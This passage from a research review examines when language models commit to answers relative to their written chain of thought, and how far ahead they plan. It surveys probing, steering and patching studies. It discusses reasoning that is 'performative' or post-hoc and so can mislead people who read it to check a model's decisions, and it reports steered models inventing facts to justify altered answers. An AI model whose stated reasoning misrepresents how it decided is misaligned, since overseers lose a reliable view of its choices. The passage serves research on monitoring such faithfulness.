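Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens. The model might commit to an answer or an action, usually one of a few options, before it starts to reason or halfway through. The text after that point would then not show how the model chose, and could mislead someone who reads it to check the model's decisions.

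### Decisions readable before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's choice between calling a tool, such as a volume control, and replying without one. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two benchmarks and lists of available tools. Linear probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

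About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dipped, and by the end it had returned to nearly 1. The probe decoded the same choice before the reasoning as at the end more than 80% of the time. The dip could mean that reasoning introduces real doubt, but it could also come from the method, because the first probe is always applied to the same kind of token, while the token 5% of the way through can be any word. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance in the middle of reasoning, even where a probe that pools many tokens could decode the answer.

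A bigger concern is that the choice is often predictable from the prompt alone. One of the benchmarks mixes requests that an available tool can handle with requests that none of the tools fit. A probe could succeed by detecting whether a suitable tool exists, even if the model has not yet decided anything. A classifier trained only on the prompt text would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from this.

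In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. Their prompts end with "Let's think step by step:", and they read the model's state at the final colon. They took the difference between the average of the states that led to "yes" and the average of those that led to "no", then scored new questions by how closely their states pointed in that direction. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

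| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the model gains from reasoning, the less accurately the probe can predict its answer in advance. In the other four models, the AUROC for logical deduction was only 0.69 to 0.78. The probe seems to predict the model's own answer rather than the correct one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988.

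An answer that is readable this early may still change. Cox and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models usually did not need their reasoning to answer these questions. But when they inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

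### Steering the early decision

Both groups also tried to change the decision by steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a vector from the states before the reasoning and added or subtracted it at three strengths. The table shows how often the choice flipped at the highest strength, with 100 examples per cell.

| Model and benchmark | From tool call to no call | From no call to tool call |
|---|---|---|
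| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Their own summary gives the range as 7% to 79%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the choices, so general disruption doesn't explain the effect. The reasoning often changed to fit the new choice. For example, when a user said "play baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, its reasoning justified setting the volume to 100.

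But Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector while the model read the prompt and again at every token it generated, so it also acted on the reasoning and the final choice. The experiment shows that the direction influences the decision, but not that the decision was already fixed before the reasoning began. Steering also flipped Qwen3-4B's decision more often with reasoning than without it (62% against 29% for inducing tool calls on When2Call). Adding the vector at every token of a long text could explain this difference. Steering only the last token of the prompt, as Maar and colleagues steered a single token in couplets, would be a better test of early commitment.

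Cox and colleagues likewise steered at every token after the prompt. They compared their probe's vectors with random orthogonal vectors of the same length. At high strengths, the random vectors flipped about half the answers, as one would expect if the model had started guessing. The probe's vectors always flipped more, most clearly in the largest Gemma and Qwen models. In a reasoning model, however, both kinds of vector flipped few answers. When steering produced a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented a fact to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

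### Decisions that form while the model reasons

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and reasoned about whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The decision was hardly readable before the reasoning, when a probe for it had an AUROC of 0.664, about the same as the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. The probe stayed close to this baseline for most of the reasoning, improved only near the end, and had an AUROC of 0.976 after the reasoning.

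The low early figure is informative because the same method can detect an early decision when there is one. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned a version of the model to give its decision immediately. At the same position in the prompt, a probe predicted that version's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text classifier. The high figure after the reasoning is less informative because, as Mendi and Bent point out, the probe may be detecting the reasons the model has already written.

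The reasoning also had some effect on the decision. Cutting it short changed many decisions, and replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more, so much of the effect came from disturbing the format. When Mendi and Bent kept the first half of the real reasoning, the decisions moved back towards the original ones. They describe the content's contribution as modest but reliable.

This result fits the pattern in Cox and colleagues' data. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke in 99% of the cases that called for silence, so it had no useful judgement about when to speak before it started reasoning. The model did represent some relevant facts early. The kind of contribution the conversation lacked, such as a correction or a definition, was most readable before the reasoning and became less readable as the model wrote.

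Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast within single models. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: by applying a probe that pools the model's states so far, by forcing the model to answer, and by having another language model read the text and report whether it indicates an answer yet.

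On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answers and the text reader all started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's. In DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. In GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty had less effect in that model.

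They call reasoning "performative" if the model is already confident in its answer but the text doesn't show it. Asked what "New World Order" meant, for example, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe gave one of them a probability above 90% from the start. But a confident answer can still change. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% for an answer that is correct only in Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning took the difference between versions into account, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another option.

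When the probe stayed above 90% throughout a response, the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation less than half as often (0.020 times per step, against 0.045 in other responses). This suggests these events often reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues could not establish whether they consistently came before or after shifts in the probe, because the pattern changed with the model, the dataset and the length of the window.

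Models can also commit early to a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines image-based multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered incorrectly after reasoning. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option was already ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead at every later checkpoint. In the rest, its lead became stable only in the second half.

### The commitment boundary

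In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that commitment during reasoning is abrupt. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on logic puzzles, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems. They cut off each reasoning text before its first sentence and then after each sentence, forced an answer at each cut, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence.

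If X(i) is the input that contains the first i sentences, the step confidence is

p(i) = max over a of P(a | X(i))

where a ranges over the possible first tokens of the answer. (The paper prints "arg max", which would return a token and not a probability, and its appendix instead describes p(i) as the probability of the final answer's first token.) The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

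Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i−1)

i* = the value of i for which Δ(i) is largest

To compare texts, Scalena and colleagues rescaled the confidence so that 0 is its value without reasoning and 1 is its value with the full reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the rescaled confidence was close to 0 or 1 for most sentences. The largest rise in a text was typically 4.6 times the second largest, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 4.9 over 3,119 texts.

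The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. In Gemma 4, it often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the dataset. Many texts also contained confident guesses at other answers before the boundary. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's texts averaged 688 tokens with such guesses and 306 without them.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But Scalena and colleagues removed much of the effect of difficulty by dropping every text in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. These are the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers. The boundary positions that Scalena and colleagues report therefore apply only to questions on which the reasoning helped.

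### How abrupt is the boundary?

The selection of texts also affects the claim that confidence rises abruptly. Scalena and colleagues kept a text only if the full reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so every text in the sample had to contain a substantial rise, though it could have been spread over many sentences. The evidence for abruptness is the ratio of 4.6 between the largest rise and the next. The existence of a boundary is not evidence, because any series of numbers has a largest step.

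Even this ratio doesn't require a single decisive sentence. Suppose three sentences each add 3.4 to the log-odds of the answer, taking them from −5.1 to +5.1:

| After sentence | Log-odds | Probability | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.1 | 0.6% | – |
| 1 | −1.7 | 15.4% | 14.8 points |
| 2 | +1.7 | 84.6% | 69.1 points |
| 3 | +5.1 | 99.4% | 14.8 points |

All three sentences add the same amount to the log-odds, but the middle one raises the probability 4.7 times as much as either of the others. The data rule out a steady climb over 20 or 30 sentences, which would give a ratio close to 1. They show that confidence typically rises within a few sentences, but not that a single sentence causes the whole rise.

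The interval around 4.6 is also probably too narrow, because Scalena and colleagues sampled up to 16 texts per question from gpt-oss-20b, and texts about the same question are likely to be similar. On MATH-500, at least half of the confident wrong guesses typically recurred when the model solved the same problem again.

The method cuts the text only at the ends of sentences, so it always places the boundary at a punctuation mark. The result is therefore not evidence that full stops have a special role in commitment. The method may also make commitment look more abrupt than it is, because all the changes within a long sentence appear as one step. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that commitment may occur in the middle of a sentence.

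*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) avoids this restriction by testing gpt-oss-20b's preferred action about every 20 tokens. It defines commitment as the earliest tested point after which the preferred action never changes. All 1,276 decisions have such a point, but here too the definition guarantees one, even when the preferred action keeps switching until just before the end. The reasoning text itself contains an identifiable commitment to an action in only 753 of the decisions.

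It would also be useful to know how often the boundary sentence states the answer. If a sentence ends with "so x = 7", the model can copy the 7 when the experimenter asks for an answer. Confidence would then jump at that sentence even if the earlier calculation had already settled the result.

### What the rest of the reasoning still does

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, a set of hard mathematics problems, shifted a random share of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction, and then made the model answer.

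| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison favours their conclusion because the two conditions are not symmetrical. When they altered numbers before the boundary, they removed everything after it, so the model had only the altered text. When they altered numbers after the boundary, they left the earlier text intact, and that text was enough to produce the answer. A fairer test would alter the numbers before the boundary and keep the original text after it, which might allow the model to recover.

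Even in this set-up, changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model uses the later text and can follow it when it contradicts the earlier text. "Redundant" describes the later reasoning better than "epiphenomenal", because that reasoning usually repeats or confirms what the model already has but can still affect the answer if it differs.

It is hard to tell from the wording which side of the boundary the model is on. Sentences that open with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after it as before. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' result, because they compared whole high-confidence responses with lower-confidence ones, not the earlier and later parts of one response.

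Cutting the reasoning short also measures the answer a model would give at that point, which may not be its final answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the probability that the model would be correct if it stopped now from the probability that it will be correct if it continues. Suppose a model partway through a calculation would be right 30% of the time if it had to answer immediately, but 90% of the time if it could finish. Its forced answer would then often differ from its final one. Testing whether the outcome is settled at a given point would require letting the model continue from there many times and checking whether it always reaches the same answer.

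A model cued to give an answer may resume its calculation instead of answering immediately. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) excludes such cases. It also distinguishes between being able to give the correct answer at one point and giving it at every later point tested.

### Short leads and short horizons

Zhang and colleagues measured commitment token by token instead of sentence by sentence. Qwen3-4B filled in a short template ending with a yes-or-no verdict. In three versions, the question was whether the sum of four numbers is even. In the fourth, it was whether one sum is larger than another. On average, the model's preference became stable 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict in the parity versions and 31 tokens before in the comparison. In a stricter repeat, these leads shrank to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for parity and to 13.7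 for the comparison.

The template may explain the shortest leads. Just before the verdict, the parity template requires a line that says "even" or "odd", and that word determines the answer. A lead of about four tokens begins roughly at the start of the verdict line, so the preference may become stable only after the model has written that word. In the main run, the preference on the comparison task was stable almost from the beginning, with a lead of 31 tokens out of about 37. A rough estimate is often enough to tell which of two sums is larger, but not whether a sum is even.

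A strong preference earlier in the text did not reliably predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that treats the model as committed once its preference reaches their margin and has favored the same option for three tokens. On the parity tasks, that option matched the final answer only 51% or 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Rules they tuned on other examples were right 97% to 100% of the time on parity, but only after the model had written at least 65% of the text that precedes the verdict.

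Steering failed to flip the answers, but it was too weak to reverse most preferences, so the failure doesn't show that the answers were fixed. At the highest strength, steering moved the preference in the intended direction in 68% of states, but by only 0.115 on average, while the typical preference was 2.58 away from the point where it would flip.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, also found little long-range foresight. They trained small nonlinear probes, which they call Tele-Lens, on the hidden states throughout the reasoning to predict later tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. They argue that if the model had a precise overall plan from the start, such probes should be able to detect it early.

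On tasks with several dependent steps, such as deciding whether a digit occurs an even number of times in a sequence, the final answer became readable only at the end. On general knowledge questions, the early states contained some information about the answer, but predictions from them were less accurate than the answers the model gave without any reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this early information a gist rather than a plan. Predictions of later tokens became less accurate with distance, and predictions of the total length were unreliable except where the task offered a shortcut.

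The gist was still useful for identifying easy questions. Xu and colleagues used it to decide when to skip the reasoning, which they did on 12.4% of MMLU questions and 16.2% of questions from a commonsense test, and overall accuracy fell by 0.03. Their results are consistent with Boppana and colleagues' finding that some easy questions need no reasoning, though Xu and colleagues describe the early signal more cautiously.

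### The final answer or the next word

Written reasoning often mentions several options before the final answer. Suppose a model writes "It can't be blue, so it must be green." Just before "blue", its state has to contain whatever produces that word, even though the answer will be "green". A probe for the final answer might therefore pick up a word the model is about to write. When that word is also the final answer, the probe appears to have detected a decision.

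Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes at the same positions, one to predict the option the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer. They used DecisionDepth, an artificial task in which the model works through rules to choose among several candidates. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and kept only texts in which the correct candidate had not yet appeared and the final answer was correct. This ensured that the next option and the final answer always differed.

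In Qwen3.5-4B, over 353 texts, the probe for the next option was right 96.6% of the time and the probe for the final answer 22.1%. Guessing would give 23.4% for the next option and 18.6% for the final answer. The first figure is higher because the next option is never the correct one, which leaves one candidate fewer to guess from. Han and colleagues subtract these baselines to get the gap:

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

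In Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies were 86.7% and 24.0%. The result was similar for Qwen3.5-4B on a public set of logic puzzles (70.5% and 16.6%), although some of those positions came after the model had named the correct answer.

The low accuracy for the final answer could mean that the probe was too weak to detect it. To check, Han and colleagues added a signal for the correct candidate to the hidden states. With the signal at a tenth of its full strength, the probe's accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B rose from 22% to 32%, so the probe would have detected a signal of this kind. The model might still encode its answer in another form that the probe can't read.

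They also tracked how the final answer became readable as the model approached the point in its conclusion where it first wrote it:

| Position | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the answer | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

The drop after the answer suggests that the probe is not detecting a settled decision, since there is no obvious reason for a settled decision to fade as soon as the model has written it down.

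The order reversed in a different setting, where Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on. Han and colleagues used a probe that pools all the states so far, like that of Boppana and colleagues. They tested every position where the next option letter within 64 tokens differed from the final answer. Over 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23. The final answer clearly had the larger margin, but the sizes of the two margins are hard to compare because the final answer stays the same throughout a text while the next letter keeps changing.

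The probe predicted the model's own answer, even when that answer was wrong. On the 102 questions Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. The probe also beat its baseline by 40 points at positions before any option appeared in the reasoning, so it can't have been copying a letter from that text.

Han and colleagues cannot say what caused the reversal, because the task, the positions, the probe and the use of reasoning mode all changed together. They tried to run the artificial task with the second method, but the probes for the next option failed to learn. The reversal probably does not depend on a change of model, since an exploratory test of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU also favoured the final answer. The task seems a plausible cause. On DecisionDepth, a probe at the end of the prompt did no better than chance,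 and the model may not have worked out the answer by the time it named its first wrong candidate. Many MMLU questions need only recall, so the answer could be available from the start.

### Which early decisions this calls into question

Confusing a decision with the next word matters most for answers that become readable late. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues and of Mendi and Bent, the answer becomes sharply more readable at the end of reasoning, perhaps partly because the model is about to write it. The model may have decided earlier, in a form that the probe missed.

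This objection applies much less to probes at the end of the prompt, where the next token is usually the first word of the reasoning and not the name of an option. The early signals that Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues found there therefore need another explanation if they are not decisions. The more serious objection remains that these signals may reflect information in the prompt, especially for tool use.

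Boppana and colleagues' finding of early answers on easy questions is also fairly well supported, because Han and colleagues used similar questions and a similar probe and could read the final answer before the reasoning had named any option. On harder questions, the answer becomes readable gradually, and part of that increase could come from options the model is about to name. Training a second probe at the same positions to predict the next option would show how much.

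Scalena and colleagues locate their boundary with forced answers rather than a probe, so the objection doesn't apply directly. But a related problem could affect the confident wrong guesses before the boundary. A model forced to answer right after discussing an option may repeat it without having settled on it. Comparing each guess with the last option named in the text would show how often this happens.

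In intervention experiments too, an effect on the next candidate a model names can be mistaken for an effect on its final answer. In an exploratory experiment on DecisionDepth, Han and colleagues replaced the state just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention.

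## How model size and training move the point of commitment

Claude 3.5 Haiku held candidate rhymes at the newline, but the small open models did not, which suggests that larger models commit earlier. Testing this requires models that differ in little besides size. Families such as Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 come close, because models within each family largely share a design.

### The newline at fourteen sizes

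Ma and Rui repeated their couplet experiments on 14 models. The probe gap in the table is the accuracy at the newline minus the accuracy at the first token of the second line, at the layer where the difference is largest. The last two columns come from patching every layer at once.

| Model | Probe gap at the newline | New rhyme, state replaced at the rhyme word | New rhyme, state replaced at the newline |
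|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.11 | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | above zero | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | above zero | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.38 | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | not clear | 59–87% | 0–2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | above zero | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 8B | not clear | 1–53% | 2–7% |
| Qwen3 14B | – | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | above zero | 76% | 1% |

The rhyme becomes easier to decode at the newline as models grow, but only Gemma-3-27B uses that information much. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large, yet its newline has almost no effect on the rhyme, so size alone does not make a model plan the rhyme there.

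Some zeros in the last column are more informative than others. In Qwen3-0.6B, even replacing the rhyme word's own state gave the new rhyme in only 1% of lines, so the model couldn't have shown an effect at the newline either. Its 7% at the newline is probably noise, as are the similar figures for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. Gemma-3-12B provides the strongest null result, because replacing the state at the rhyme word gave the new rhyme in 90% of lines, while replacing it at the newline never did.

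Ma and Rui's one positive result among 14, in Gemma-3-27B, can't establish their suggestion that a planning site depends on a specific combination of scale and architecture. The smaller Gemma-3 models show that the family's design isn't enough to produce one. Ma and Rui leave open what sets Gemma-3-27B apart, and their results can't distinguish a threshold between 12 and 27 billion parameters from a peculiarity in how Google trained the largest model. Maar and colleagues found strong newline steering in Gemma2 9B, so a model doesn't need 27 billion parameters to have a planning site.

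### Different tasks, different thresholds

For grammar, size has a more regular effect. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", even where "an" was correct. The rate of correct "an" rose smoothly through the 4 and 8 billion parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion. In the subtraction problems, where "is" was the harder choice, the 4-billion-parameter model was just below chance and the 8-billion-parameter model had perfect accuracy. In the Chinese test, the share of measure words that changed as expected rose with model size from 20% to 52%.

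There is therefore no single size at which Qwen3 starts to plan. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with common tasks where planning reduces the training loss most. Planning is demanding because a model has to represent the later word and also learn how that word should affect the earlier ones. These effects are specific to the task, so learning how "accountant" affects the article before it doesn't help a model rhyme.

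The number of active planning features suggests where the models fail. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models seldom had any, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many whether or not it chose correctly. The mid-sized models tended to have few when they chose wrongly, so they usually seem to fail because they don't represent the noun strongly enough before the article. The largest model failed less often, probably at a later step, in going from the noun to "an".

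Given the correct article, even the small models produced the intended noun fairly often. In this task, a larger model seems to commit to the noun one token earlier, before the article instead of after it.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that forward planning improves with model size before backward planning does, which fits their couplet results. In children's stories, at most about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's steered outputs contained the injected word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording to it. But this order may come partly from the measurements, since a changed rhyme is easier to detect than slight preparation for it. The order also applies mainly to planning over longer distances, since choosing "an" to suit the next word is backward planning, and the 4-billion-parameter model already does that some of the time.

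### Better planning or better rhyming?

Maar and colleagues found effects in models from 1 billion parameters up, and these effects generally grew with model size. This held for steering towards a new rhyme, shifts in the probabilities of mid-line words, and recovering the rhyme from the second line alone. Across models, these measures correlated with one another and with how often a model rhymed.

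That correlation makes the trend hard to interpret, because larger models rhyme more often and steering therefore has more rhymes to redirect. The steered rhyme rate nearly always matches the ordinary rate, so dividing the steered rate by the ordinary one would remove most of the trend. More frequent rhyming probably also explains why Qwen3's response to patching at the rhyme word rises from 1% to 76% in Ma and Rui's table. Separating planning from rhyming skill would require comparing models of different sizes only on couplets that all of them rhyme.

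In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong and colleagues tested probes for two features of a whole response, its length and the animal in a story, on ten instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each of four model families, the probes did better on larger models. Across families, model size did not predict probe performance well, and Dong and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture also matter.

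These results concern only what a probe can read. Larger models usually have wider hidden states and more layers. Dong and colleagues reported the best result from a search over layers and probe sizes, so the larger models had more chances to score well. A larger model may also respond to similar prompts more consistently, which would make its responses easier to predict even without planning. Patching would help rule this out. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the last token's state between story prompts, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested.

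### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning trains a finished base model further, on requests and good responses to them. Its effect on planning depends on the task.

- **Rhymes.** Instruction-tuned models scored higher on most of Maar and colleagues' measures, but they also rhymed better.
- **Articles.** From 1.7 billion parameters up, Qwen3 base models chose "an" correctly slightly more often than the instruction-tuned versions did.
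- **Verbs.** Only the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models learned to choose "is" reliably, although the base models could do the subtraction.
- **Response length.** For Qwen2-7B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.85 after instruction tuning and 0.57 before.
- **Number of reasoning steps.** The same correlation was 0.82 after instruction tuning and 0.84 before.

Hanna and Ameisen attribute the contrast between articles and verbs to the training data, because descriptions of professions resemble ordinary web text, while arithmetic is a focus of instruction tuning. The contrast between length and reasoning steps may have a similar cause. A tuned model learns roughly how long a response to each kind of request should be, whereas a base model may keep writing, so the length of its response is harder to predict from the prompt.

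None of this supports a general claim that instruction tuning creates early commitment. The best evidence against that claim is that Maar and colleagues could steer both the base and the tuned versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B at the newline. These models had therefore learned to use the newline by the end of pretraining.

### Why predicting the next token can reward preparation

In pretraining, a model learns only to predict the next token, so it may seem odd that it would store anything for later. But later positions also read its hidden states, and their losses count too. Training adds up the prediction losses at all positions, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the total. If θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, the gradient (the direction of adjustment) is

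∇L = Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ ∇ℓⱼ(θᵢ)

where ∇ℓⱼ(θᵢ) is the effect of the weights at position i on the loss at position j. The first sum rewards a state for predicting the very next token. The second rewards it for helping with tokens further on.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much the second sum matters. They distinguish two ways a state could become useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what the next token requires, and this happens to help later too.

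To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which leaves out the second sum. Later positions could still read earlier states, but the training signal could not flow back through attention to change how the model computed those states. A myopically trained model can use breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. The difference in loss between it and an ordinary model, called the myopia gap, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

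They first built a task that is very hard without preparation. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, and it has to output

yₙ = xₙ if the switch is off

yₙ = sin(10·xₙ₋₁) + sin(10·xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10·xₙ₋₁₀) if the switch is on

A two-layer model can do this well if it computes one sine at each position in the first layer and adds up the last ten in the second. If it doesn't compute the sines in advance, it has to compute all ten at once. The table gives the loss divided by the probability that the switch is on. A model that always answers zero would score 1.26.

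| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

In the ordinary models, linear probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, although it was of no use for the current output. The model in the first row learned to compute this sine even though there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions will need it.

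Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues padded the numbers with zeros, which are trivial to predict but give the model extra positions to compute in. With longer padding, an ordinary model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while a myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%.

### A small effect in language, growing with size

The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions. Reading earlier positions therefore lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model, which isn't trained to prepare information for later positions, gets 94% of that benefit. Most of the useful information in this small model's earlier states is therefore breadcrumbs,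 meaning features computed for the immediate prediction that also help with later ones.

Preparing for later tokens also barely worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions. Wu and colleagues trained another network that read the ordinary model's earlier states but could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where there is little earlier context, but fell behind as the text grew.

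Wu and colleagues then tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million parameters up. This is the most direct evidence that larger models prepare more for later tokens. However, they started from finished models and briefly trained each one both normally and myopically, so the gap partly measures how much preparation the myopic training undid. They also used smaller batches for larger models, so the largest received eight times as many updates as the 70-million-parameter model, which could explain some of the growth in the gap.

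Pre-caching also covers much more than commitment. A state can record that the last word was a verb, or compute a sine, without favouring any particular later word. The myopia gap shows that preparation helps, but not what the model prepares or how far ahead. On texts of 64 tokens, it also can't detect long-range preparation.

### Readable features that no later token needed

A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), describes a third way for a state to acquire content that the next token doesn't require, called circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps with the next token at one position, the weights that compute it will tend to compute it at other positions too, whether or not anything there needs it.

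Rofin and colleagues studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello. At any point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes could read both these squares and the others from the model's states, though they read the relevant ones better. The researchers then retraced the training run and estimated how much each part of the gradient had contributed to these representations. For squares that didn't affect the next move, both pre-caching (95% interval 0.55 to 3.05) and sharing (2.93 to 9.91) contributed, and sharing probably contributed more.

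Transformers apply the same attention heads at every token position, which could explain why probes find the rhyme at the newline in Llama-3.1-70B even though replacing the state there has no effect. Near the end of the second line, the model needs heads that fetch the sound of the first line's rhyme word. Those heads also run at the newline, and might fetch the sound there even if no later token uses it. The rhyme would then be readable at the newline as a side effect of the model rhyming well, which would fit the way the probe gap grows with model size. No one seems to have tested this explanation.

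Pre-caching makes some computations possible that sharing can't. In another of Rofin and colleagues' tasks, the model reads a random sequence and then has to produce the token that most often followed "A". To do this, it has to mark each position right after an "A" as it reads the sequence, even though the mark doesn't help predict the next random token. Models trained myopically never learned the task.

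Predicting the next token and storing information for later ones might compete when one state has to do both. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra position, and positions more than 64 tokens later can read only the original one. This lowered the loss at every model size, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

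Monea and colleagues also trained a control with the same extra computation, in which one position still served both purposes. The extra computation accounts for 0.021 of the improvement in the smallest model and 0.048 in the largest, so it explains the growth with size. Separating the purposes accounts for the other 0.019 to 0.021 at all five sizes. The two purposes therefore seem to compete, but only mildly, and no more in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

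### Why failing to prepare costs little

One feature of pretraining, called teacher forcing, also works against planning. At every position, the model predicts the next token of a human-written text from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed how this can prevent a model from learning to look ahead.

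The task uses a graph with several arms leading out from a start node. The model receives the list of connections, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal.

1. To choose the first node correctly, the model has to find out which arm ends at the goal. This is the only step that requires foresight.
2. In training, the model sees the correct first node before it predicts the second, so it can find the second by looking up what the first is connected to. The same trick works for every later node.
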